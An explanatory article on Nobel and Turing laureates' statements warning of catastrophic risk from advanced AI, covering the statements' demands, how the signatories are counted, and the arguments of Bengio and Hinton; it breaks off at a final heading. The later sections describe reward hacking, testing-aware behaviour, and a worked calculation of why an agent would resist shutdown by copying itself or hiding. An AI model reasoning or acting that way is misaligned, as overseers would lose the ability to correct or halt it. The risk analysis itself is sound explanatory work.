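# Warnings by Nobel and Turing laureates about catastrophic risk from unregulated advanced AI

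## What advanced AI, catastrophic risk and lack of regulation mean

Since 2023, winners of the Nobel Prize and of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, have publicly warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. They address governments as much as companies. A few companies are building increasingly capable systems, and the signatories believe the law does not require these companies to keep the systems safe. Other laureates, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, reject the warning. They disagree partly because people use some words loosely, especially "unregulated".

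### Frontier AI and what it can do

The warnings concern general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images and programming, whereas older systems did only one. Frontier AI, or advanced AI, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a convenient guide to the technology. Governments initiated the assessment at a 2023 summit in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed.

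Developers train such a system on very large amounts of text, images or other data instead of writing out the rules it follows. The system is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected computing units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the next attempt, and over many rounds the network learns patterns in the data. Developers then refine the result, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward signal for good behaviour and training strengthens whatever earned the reward. By early 2026 a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, according to Bengio and colleagues, and researchers still understood the inner workings of these models poorly.

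A basic chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an AI agent pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. Bengio and colleagues consider agents riskier because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage.

In December 2026 the strongest systems can do original work at the top of some fields. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of roughly 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Two organisations behind the checking software endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). In software, the best agents often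 finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Older measurements are misleading on this point. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, found agents reliable on some coding tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They also called that generation's abilities "jagged", since systems that could answer graduate-level science questions had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

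Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Campaigns define it slightly differently. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI, Hardin (2026) defines it as AI that can outperform "all humans at most cognitive tasks". AI could reach this level through automated AI research, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Bengio and colleagues mention that this could dramatically accelerate progress before 2030.

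Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. It is a problem because developers shape a model by correction and reward, and have no simple way to check what it has learned. The 2026 assessment, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes misaligned systems as having "goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society more broadly".

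### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the collapse of a society. Existential risk is the extreme case, the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. Both terms refer to a chance, so someone can think a catastrophe unlikely and still find the risk too high to accept.

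Laureates have signed statements about risks of very different severity. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) centres on a single sentence about extinction. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) lists engineered pandemics alongside mass unemployment and disinformation. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates backed a statement on the economy, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) presents as a call to prepare for a change larger than the Industrial Revolution. Such a change could hurt many people without being a catastrophe in the sense above.

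The warnings describe three main routes to disaster:

- Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with AI, for example in a cyberattack or in the design of a biological weapon.
- Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.
- Concentration of power means that a small group, in a company or a government, uses AI to gain a hold over everyone else that courts and elections cannot undo.

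Bengio's warning in July 2026 covered both misuse and loss of control. Kawamori's *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, an article for the United Nations' news service, quotes him as saying that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious ...".

### Four meanings of "unregulated"

Hardly any country leaves AI unregulated in the literal sense that no law applies to it. Fraud law still applies when a chatbot drafts a fraudulent email, and a company that sells an AI product must follow the same contract and consumer law as any other seller.

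A more serious complaint is that the law covers uses of AI but not its development. For example, a government might forbid the police to use AI for mass surveillance but let a company train a far more capable model without permission. The superintelligence statement that Hardin describes addresses this gap by calling for a prohibition on developing the technology, whatever its eventual use. Licensing is a milder remedy that would require developers to get official permission before training or releasing a system.

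Some laws regulate AI developers only by requiring disclosure. A company must publish its safety policy and report serious incidents, but officials cannot block the release of a model that did badly in the company's own tests. The published policy is often a voluntary safety framework, which sets out how the company will test its models and when it will hold them back. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and they describe the management of AI risk as still largely voluntary.

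Binding rules are legal duties that a public authority can enforce, unlike a company's own promises. A rule is binding in name only if it goes unenforced, which may happen because the regulator lacks the staff to inspect anything or because the states that signed an agreement gave nobody the power to check their compliance.

Most of the laureates' warnings concern these last three gaps rather than a total absence of law. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to "build upon and enforce" existing international frameworks and corporate commitments, which assumes there is something to enforce. Kawamori reports Bengio's complaint that the world lacks "the right national or even international governance tools". Campaigners sometimes use "unregulated" more loosely. Hardin cites a poll in which 5% of Americans supported the "current status quo of unregulated development", although a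 few jurisdictions had by then begun to turn safety practices into legal requirements. Listing statutes therefore rebuts only the literal claim that there is no law. Testing the other claims means examining what the statutes require and who checks compliance.

### The prizes and the people who recur

Alfred Nobel's will provided for prizes in physics, chemistry, medicine, literature and peace; an economics prize followed in 1968. The Nobel Prize "rewards science, humanism and peace efforts", according to the official summary *To the greatest benefit to humankind since 1900*. Computing has no Nobel, and its nearest equivalent is the Turing Award, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has given since 1966. *A. M. Turing Award*, a page by ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI), describes the award as recognizing contributions "of lasting and major technical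 importance to the computer field".

Strictly, a laureate is an individual who won one of these prizes, but campaigns sometimes also count people connected to an organisation that won. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* advertises 15 "Nobel Prize and Turing Award recipients", of whom twelve are laureates in the strict sense. The other three are connected to the Nobel Peace Prize through organisations that won it: Ahmet Üzümcü through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and Jean Jouzel and Riccardo Valentini through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

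Eight names from computing and the natural sciences come up again and again in the debate, on one side or the other.

| Laureate | Prize | Work rewarded | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Turing Award 2018; Nobel Prize in Physics 2024 | Deep neural networks; machine learning with neural networks | Machine learning |
| Yoshua Bengio | Turing Award 2018 | Deep neural networks | Machine learning |
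| Yann LeCun | Turing Award 2018 | Deep neural networks | Machine learning |
| Andrew Barto | Turing Award 2024 | Reinforcement learning | Machine learning |
| Richard Sutton | Turing Award 2024 | Reinforcement learning | Machine learning |
| Demis Hassabis | Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024 | Prediction of protein structures with AI | AI; head of Google DeepMind |
| John Hopfield | Nobel Prize in Physics 2024 | A neural network that stores and recalls patterns | Physics |
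| Andrew Yao | Turing Award 2000 | Theory of computation, including cryptography | Theoretical computer science |

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks, the layered kind behind today's models (ACM SIGAI, *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*, 2019). Barto and Sutton began to formulate reinforcement learning as a general problem in the early 1980s. They asked how a system can learn to maximize its long-run reward without knowing its surroundings or the rewards in advance. ACM (2025) cites ChatGPT as a recent product of the method because a late phase of its training used rewards based on human feedback.

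The physics prize went to Hopfield, a physicist, and Hinton, who spent his career in machine learning. Hopfield devised a network that stores an image as a low-energy state, an idea he took from the physics of magnetic materials. Given a damaged copy, the network updates its units one at a time so that the energy falls, until it reaches the stored image most like the copy. Hinton extended the idea into the Boltzmann machine, which learns the typical features of a set of examples and can produce new ones (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024). Hopfield's network is a forerunner of modern AI, but he does not develop frontier systems.

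Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave him and his colleague John Jumper half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold2, an AI model that has predicted the structure of virtually all of the 200 million known proteins. Yao, a computer scientist, won the Turing Award for work outside machine learning. *Princeton University's Andrew Chi Chih Yao* (Tsinghua University, 2001) credits him with the first convincing definition of a pseudorandom number generator, which is important for cryptography, and with founding the study of how little two parties need to communicate to compute something together.

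The economics laureates are experts on markets, trade, banking and institutions, not on how AI systems work. Daron Acemoglu, however, has studied automation for years and served with Hinton and Yao as a senior adviser to Bengio and colleagues. Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The news site The Decoder lists Acemoglu and Stiglitz, with Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, among the signatories of the July 2026 statement on the economy.

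Some signatories are scientists in other fields, such as Jennifer Doudna, who shared a chemistry Nobel for the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The peace laureates include Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, neither of whom has a technical background in AI. Ressa took up the subject because of the spread of lies on social media, and she now co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI with Bengio.

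## What Nobel and Turing laureates have signed since 2023

Laureates have warned about AI in their own speeches and papers, but campaigners and journalists mostly cite the statements that laureates signed together. Eight of these appeared between March 2023 and December 2026. Their subjects range from human extinction to lost jobs, and their demands range from a worldwide prohibition to a private resolution by individual engineers, so the phrase "the laureates' warning" is ambiguous unless the statement is named.

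### A pause and a single sentence (2023)

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest public model. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public pause that outsiders could verify, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write common safety protocols, which independent auditors would check.

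The signatories argued that AI able to compete with humans posed "profound risks to society and humanity". They presented the dangers as questions about propaganda, the automation of jobs and the "loss of control of our civilization". They also pointed out that society had paused other technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects". They did not estimate how likely these dangers were.

Bengio signed, and so did Hopfield, more than a year before his Nobel Prize. Hinton, who still worked at Google, did not. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign because, unlike most critics, he thought the letter was "asking for too little". He wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but he saw the danger in AI smarter than humans and thought a laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing.

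In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement of 22 words. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it short so that people who disagreed about remedies could still sign. It therefore proposes no law, deadline or institution that a government could adopt or refuse. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award in 2015. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, received his Nobel Prize in 2024.

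### Red lines and a prohibition (2024–2025)

The demands became more specific when Chinese and Western scientists began to draft texts together through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of closed meetings. In September 2024, after a meeting in Venice, the participants warned that loss of control or malicious use of AI could lead to "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". Three Turing Award winners, Bengio, Hinton and Yao, signed the statement.

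They asked states to agree on how to prepare for an AI emergency and to set up institutions to handle one. They also said that developers should have to demonstrate the safety of models that exceed certain danger thresholds, and that governments and donors should pay for independent research into verification, meaning ways for one country to check what another has built. At a meeting in Beijing earlier that year, the group had proposed specific prohibitions, including one on systems that can copy or improve themselves without human oversight. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites these prohibitions as a precedent.

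The peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Three organisations ran it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The launch release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations. The totals have since risen to over 300 individuals and over 90 organisations.

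The signatories wrote that AI's current course "presents unprecedented dangers", and that many experts expect human control to become harder in the coming years. They asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". A red line here is a prohibition that applies in all circumstances. The organisers distinguish prohibited uses, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, from prohibited behaviours, such as a system replicating itself without permission. Another red line they suggest, the termination principle, would ban developing any system that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of it.

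These are only illustrations, as the organisers endorse no particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Laureates who signed the Global Call were therefore supporting enforceable limits in general, not any specific limit. The organisers' own suggestions for enforcement go further than the signed text, including national regulators that license advanced systems and an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

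A month later the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which made a much blunter demand. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the launch to 22 October 2025, although the institute's own release, by Hardin, now carries a date in March 2026. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it "safely and controllably" and strong public support. It includes no date, treaty or method of deciding when scientists have reached a consensus.

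Members of the public signed this statement as well as experts. About 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* covered it, and the total later passed 71,000. The organisers advertised five Nobel laureates among the signatories. Hinton, Acemoglu and the physicists John Mather and Frank Wilczek won Nobel Prizes themselves. The fifth, Beatrice Fihn, led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) when it won the Peace Prize in 2017.

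### The economy, nuclear weapons and AI company staff (2026)

Two statements backed by large groups of Nobel laureates appeared in the same week of July 2026, but neither was mainly about catastrophic risk from AI.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised "We Must Act Now", published on 13 July. Korinek was on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, and Cunningham works at METR, a group that tests AI models. "We Must Act Now" says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It lists large-scale job losses among the risks and higher living standards among the opportunities. It concludes that economists, policymakers and technology leaders should start building incentives, guardrails and institutions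 so that AI complements people.

More than 200 people signed at the launch, and close to 2,000 had signed two days later, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories include Paul Krugman, a prominent voice of the American left, as well as Tyler Cowen and the historian Niall Ferguson, who are associated with the right. Fortune (2026) read the statement as an admission that economists are "flying blind" on AI. In the release from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the Nobel economist Michael Spence gave uncertainty about the size and timing of the effects as a reason to act. The news site Silicon Canals noted that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed as individuals, so their signatures do not commit their companies.

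The Rome Declaration, in full "Humanity at the Threshold: A Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons", came three days later. It followed the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, which Pugwash, an association of scientists that works against nuclear weapons, helped to organise. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) dates the assembly to 14–16 July. Participants spent the first two days at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence outside Rome. *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*, from the Catholic news service ICN, places the signing on Rome's Capitoline Hill on 16 July.

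More than 200 people attended, including winners of the peace, medicine, economics and physics prizes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The published text, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), has the words "adopted by the participants" but no list of signatories. The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) confirms that Juan Manuel Santos and Denis Mukwege signed in Rome. Both are members of the Elders, a group of former statesmen and campaigners. Mukwege is a Congolese surgeon who shared the 2018 Peace Prize for his work against sexual violence in war.

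The declaration's main demands concern weapons. The participants want no automated system ever to make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. They call for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and for negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons. On AI development itself, they ask governments, companies and international organisations to make a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" possible through shared methods of verification and evaluation. They also oppose fully automated AI research unless people can monitor it and, if necessary, halt it. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies raised the same concern in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", about tools for slowing such research (SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026)).

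The most recent statement is *An Open Letter to Frontier AI Lab Engineers and Researchers* (Helfand and Webber, 2026), which the American magazine The Nation published on 8 December 2026. Helfand and Webber present it as a letter from antinuclear campaigners to the people who build advanced AI. AI in Context, a YouTube channel that belongs to the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, coordinated the letter. The signatories endorse only the letter, not the organisation's views.

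Their model is Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, after he learned that Germany was not close to having one. He shared the 1995 Peace Prize with Pugwash, which he helped found. The signatories write that a handful of companies are racing to build powerful AI that "they cannot reliably control". They ask engineers to write down in advance what they would refuse to help build, to consider sharing the list, and to speak out or resign if their employer crosses one of those lines. None of this requires government action. They think the opportunity is temporary, since companies need these workers' skills and consent now but "that will not be true forever".

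The table lists the eight statements with the individual laureates whose signatures are documented by name.

| Statement | Organiser | Claim | Demand | Laureates, by prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause Giant AI Experiments, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | "profound risks to society and humanity" | Six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4 | Turing: Bengio. Physics: Hopfield (prize came later) |
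| Statement on AI extinction risk, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | "risk of extinction from AI" | Make reducing it a global priority | Turing: Bengio, Hellman, Hinton. Physics: Hinton (later). Chemistry: Hassabis (later) |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, September 2024 | International Dialogues on AI Safety | "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" | Emergency agreements, proof of safety, research on verification | Turing: Bengio, Hinton, Yao. Physics: Hinton (later) |
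| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, Center for Human-Compatible AI | "unprecedented dangers" | International agreement on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | Physics: Hinton, Hopfield, Giorgio Parisi. Chemistry: Doudna. Economics: Acemoglu, Hart, Stiglitz. Peace: Ressa, Santos. Turing: Bengio, Hinton, Joseph Sifakis, Yao |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | "potential human extinction", among other concerns | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support | Physics: Hinton, Mather, Wilczek. Economics: Acemoglu. Turing: Bengio, Hinton |
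| We Must Act Now, July 2026 | Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek, Cunningham | "unprecedented transformation of our economy" | Incentives, guardrails and institutions so that AI complements people | Economics: Acemoglu, Bernanke, Simon Johnson, Krugman, Spence, Stiglitz and others. Turing: Bengio, LeCun |
| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | "an equally dangerous AI race" | Human control of nuclear weapons, disarmament, means for a coordinated AI slowdown | Peace: Mukwege, Santos; the text lists no names |
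| Open letter in The Nation, December 2026 | AI in Context (80,000 Hours) | AI that companies "cannot reliably control" | AI staff set red lines, and speak out or leave if their company crosses them | Peace: Dmitry Muratov |

### Extinction, misuse, nuclear war and the economy

Only one statement, the Center for AI Safety's sentence of 2023, is solely about extinction. Its signatories accept only that some risk of extinction exists and that reducing it deserves priority. A person who puts the chance at one in a hundred can sign it as honestly as a person who puts it at one in two, so the sentence does not show that laureates think extinction is likely.

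The Statement on Superintelligence mentions extinction in an introductory paragraph, but not in the demand for a prohibition below it. The organisers' list of concerns begins with people becoming economically obsolete, then covers lost freedoms and national security, and ends with extinction. Someone could support the prohibition because of the first concern alone, so a signature shows that a person wants a prohibition, but not necessarily that they fear extinction.

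Misuse and loss of control usually appear together. The participants in the International Dialogues named both in one sentence. The Global Call also covers both, but it is the broadest of the eight and includes even the manipulation of children, so a signature on it does not show which danger worried the signatory most. The Pause letter covers a similar range. The letter in The Nation is mainly about control. Its signatories call AI a technology "that threatens humanity" but do not describe a specific way the harm would happen. In support, they note that company leaders have themselves said humanity is at risk.

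The Rome Declaration is mainly about nuclear danger, an older threat that AI mostly makes worse. In a crisis, AI built into a command system could leave officials too little time to judge whether a warning is real. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026), a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists report on the assembly, adds that AI-assisted cyberattacks and rapid disinformation make such a crisis more likely. Countries could remove much of the danger by keeping AI out of their launch systems, however capable it became elsewhere.

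The declaration is therefore good evidence that the participants consider AI dangerous in combination with nuclear weapons. It is also some evidence, though weaker, that they consider AI dangerous on its own. They refer to "nuclear weapons, ungoverned AI, and other existential threats", and their demand to be able to halt automated AI research makes sense only if such research might get out of control. But these are a phrase and a clause in a document that ends with a long chapter on disarmament. On the page *Sign the Rome Declaration on AI & Nuclear Weapons*, the organisers invite the public to sign in order to "urge the disarming of AI-enabled nuclear systems". Anyone citing the declaration for catastrophic risk from AI itself should quote the relevant clause and not just the number of laureates who took part.

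"We Must Act Now" offers even less support for claims of catastrophic risk. It uses "may" and "could" throughout, makes no forecast of unemployment and, as Silicon Canals pointed out, does not ask for a pause. Mass unemployment would not in itself be a catastrophe in the strict sense, and the statement does not describe how it would lead to one. The list of signatories also shows that concern about unemployment is separate from concern about catastrophe, since LeCun, who rejects the warnings of catastrophe, signed the statement alongside Bengio, who has signed most of those warnings.

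The statement bears on catastrophic risk in one respect, because its signatories accept that AI "may" become far more capable within ten years. Arguments that AI could escape human control generally assume such rapid progress, and sceptics often dispute it. The signatories include economists such as Acemoglu who had previously doubted the more dramatic forecasts. It is therefore accurate to cite sixteen Nobel laureates for the view that radically more powerful AI is a serious possibility that societies should prepare for, but not for the view that it might kill people on a vast scale.

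### Counting the laureates

Within a day of the letter's publication in The Nation, news reports had attributed it to two very different groups. *노벨평화상 수상자들 “AI 개발 레드라인 정해 달라* (정, 2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, attributed it to 44 winners of the Nobel Peace Prize, citing the New York Times. *AI失控警报狂响！诺奖得主、知名学者等联名敦促划定“红线* (东方财富网, 2026), a wire report on a Chinese financial site, instead counted one peace laureate, the Russian journalist Dmitry Muratov, and the leaders of four organisations that had won the prize among more than 35 signatories.

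The figure of 44 is implausible before anyone opens the letter, because fewer than forty living people have won the Peace Prize as individuals. The letter as Helfand and Webber published it settles the question. It has nine lead signatories, and none of them has won a Nobel Prize personally. Seven are current or former leaders or founders of the four organisations:

- Ira Helfand and James Muller, of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War
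- Hussain Al-Shahristani and Karen Hallberg, of Pugwash
- Tilman Ruff, of ICAN
- Joseph Gerson and Ingeborg Breines, of the International Peace Bureau

The other two are the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Kim Campbell, a former prime minister of Canada. Muratov is not among the nine, but the magazine names him above the letter as a Nobel laureate who joined the appeal, along with "over 40 disarmament leaders". The correct count is therefore one individual laureate, or eight on a generous count that includes all seven people from the organisations. Most likely, someone arrived at 44 by mistaking all or nearly all of the signatories for laureates, since the headlines put the Nobel Prize first.

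Mistakenly describing the group as forty-four peace laureates suggests unusually broad agreement among people with little else in common. Most of the group have spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons and see the same pattern in AI. They have relevant experience of persuading scientists to consider the consequences of their work, but they come from one movement.

Counts of the Nobel laureates who signed "We Must Act Now" also differ. The organisers and most reports give sixteen, while OODA Loop's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* gives fifteen. A late signature could explain the gap, as could a reporter counting only winners of the economics prize. Sixteen is the better figure to use because the organisers keep the list.

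Hinton and Hassabis signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and Hopfield signed the Pause letter, before any of them had a Nobel Prize. All three won in October 2024. It is correct today to say that Nobel laureates signed those texts, but these three prizes could not have influenced anyone who signed at the time.

The table contains 37 signatures by 23 laureates, so adding up the counts for each statement would overstate the number of people involved, even if every count were right. Bengio signed six times, Hinton four and Acemoglu three. Excluding "We Must Act Now", which is about the economy, leaves eighteen laureates. The full list of that statement's signatories and the unpublished list from Rome would add more names, but mostly to the totals for the economy and nuclear weapons.

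## Why Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors think a catastrophe is possible

A statement short enough for hundreds of people to sign leaves out most of the reasoning. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in Science on 20 May 2024, gives the fullest version that several laureates have signed. Three of the 25 authors (Bengio, Hinton and Yao) had won the Turing Award. Another, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, had won the economics Nobel in 2002 and died two months before publication. Most of the others work on AI, but they also include a few scholars of law and policy and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues acknowledged that researchers lacked a consensus on exactly how extreme risks arise. Hinton and Bengio have each since added reasons of their own.

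### From a training signal to a conflict with people

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue that because developers reward behaviour and do not write out a model's aims, the model ends up with whatever internal tendencies earned the reward. They saw two ways for this to go wrong even when developers mean well. The reward usually captures only part of what developers want, so a system may learn to earn it without doing what they intended. For example, an agent rewarded whenever a program passes its tests could learn to tamper with the tests. Training data also never covers every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue something undesirable in a new one. A malicious developer could also build in a harmful aim on purpose.

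On its own this proves little, because a system with a slightly wrong aim might just be unhelpful. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Bengio (2025) distinguished mistakes from harmful intentions. He said a mistake might kill someone, but getting rid of humanity would take many coordinated actions over a long period. So the argument must also explain why an ordinary goal would bring an AI system into lasting conflict with people.

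The proposed reason is that money, computing power, allies and staying switched on would help an agent with almost any goal, whether it is running a shop or curing a disease. Researchers call these instrumental goals. Bengio argues that an agent has to preserve itself to make sure its goals are achieved. It would also have a motive to copy itself, since a copy with the same goals would carry on the work, and to resist any retraining that would replace those goals. Hinton made the same point in September 2026, when he warned that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

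### The off switch as a calculation

Suppose an agent always picks the action with the highest expected value. Finishing its task is worth 1, and everything else is worth 0. There is a 20% chance that people will switch it off before it finishes. If it accepts that risk, its expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

Suppose the agent can prevent the shutdown, perhaps by copying itself to another server, and the time and effort this takes reduce the value by 0.05. It is then certain to finish, so the expected value is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. This is 0.15 higher than if it allows the shutdown, even though nobody gave the agent a wish to survive, and the calculation is the same for any task.

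A penalty for resisting can make accepting the risk of shutdown the better option. The expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it, has to exceed 0.15. If people catch half of all attempts to resist, a penalty slightly above 0.3 is enough. If they catch one attempt in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 15, which is fifteen times the value of the task.

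| Number | Real-world assumption | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for finishing, 0 for anything else | The agent pursues one stable goal and cares about nothing else | A trained network may have no such goal, or several that conflict |
| 20% chance of shutdown | The agent knows that people may stop it, and counts this as a loss | An agent that does not plan ahead has nothing to prevent. At 5% or less, resisting no longer pays |
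| 0.05 cost of preventing it | Resistance is possible, cheap and sure to work | Good security can make it expensive or hopeless. At a cost of 0.2 or more, resisting no longer pays |
| 0.15 expected penalty | People can detect resistance, and training has made the agent treat detection as a loss | An agent that hides well faces almost no expected penalty |

Developers could also change the score the agent gets for being switched off. If that score were 0.8, accepting the risk would be worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, slightly more than resisting. They would have to choose the score carefully, because if it were above 1, the agent would gain by getting itself switched off. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the Science paper, has long favoured a different solution, which is to make the agent unsure what people want. It then has reason to treat an attempt to switch it off as a sign that it is making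 a mistake.

The weakest assumption is in the first row. The example describes an ideal maximizer, and a neural network that learned from text and rewards may not resemble one. Bengio has a second explanation that doesn't depend on the calculation. Models first learn to complete text that people wrote, and people generally want to stay alive, so a model may learn self-preservation by imitation. He calls this a plausible hypothesis and thinks reinforcement learning may also contribute.

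### How people could lose the ability to step in

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued that people may find it difficult to stop an advanced AI system that resists shutdown. They pointed out that controlling software is already an unsolved problem, since computer worms have long spread and avoided detection. A far more capable system could win people's trust, acquire money, influence officials and copy itself across servers around the world. AI already writes a large share of the world's code, so a future system could also insert security flaws into that code and exploit them later.

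Testing may not give enough warning. The authors noted that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because the ability might appear in a slightly different setting. A capable model might also behave well only while people are testing it. Both problems reduce the expected penalty in the shutdown example.

Much of this was conjecture in 2024. In his talk the following April, Bengio said planning over long periods was the main ability AI still lacked. He cited METR's finding that the length of task the best systems could complete was doubling every seven months. Agents that finish day-long software jobs have since closed much of that gap. By early 2026 he was saying that several of his concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

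A catastrophe could also happen without AI resisting human control. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues pointed out that an AI system has no reason to scheme for power that people give it voluntarily. Once AI is faster and cheaper than human workers, a company or an army that pays people to check each decision may fall behind a rival that does not. Each organisation might feel forced to drop its checks even if it would prefer to keep them.

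Someone who rejects the shutdown example could still accept this route. But it also has a gap, because an organisation that hands a task to AI can often take it back. The handover becomes permanent only if people forget how to do the work, or if taking it back first would put any organisation at too great a disadvantage. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors wrote that the outcome "could" be mass death and the marginalization or extinction of humanity, but did not estimate how likely this is.

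### Misuse and concentrated power

People can cause a catastrophe with AI that does exactly what they ask. Hinton distinguishes this danger from the risk that the technology itself poses, Fortune has reported. He most often mentions cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

Bengio's main worry about misuse is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company can refuse dangerous requests as long as its model stays on its own computers. Once it publishes the weights, users can delete the safety code or retrain the model to ignore its safety training, and the company cannot recall the copies. Bengio also fears that someone who wants humanity to disappear could give a powerful system that goal, and misuse would then lead directly to loss of control.

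He does not want to end publication altogether, partly because his group uses open models for safety research and because publication spreads power. In his talk he imagined a couple of countries and a few companies that have superintelligence and have learned to keep it safe. They could still use it for "economic, political, and military domination over the rest of the world". Automated AI research makes this more likely, because whoever first gets AI to design better AI might pull far ahead of everyone.

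Solving the alignment problem would not remove this danger, because an obedient system serves whoever commands it. Publishing models limits the concentration of power but makes misuse easier, and keeping them secret does the reverse. Bengio proposes that states and international organisations manage the most advanced AI together as a global public good, though he admits that avoiding both risks is "really difficult".

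### The proposals of 2024 and what became of them

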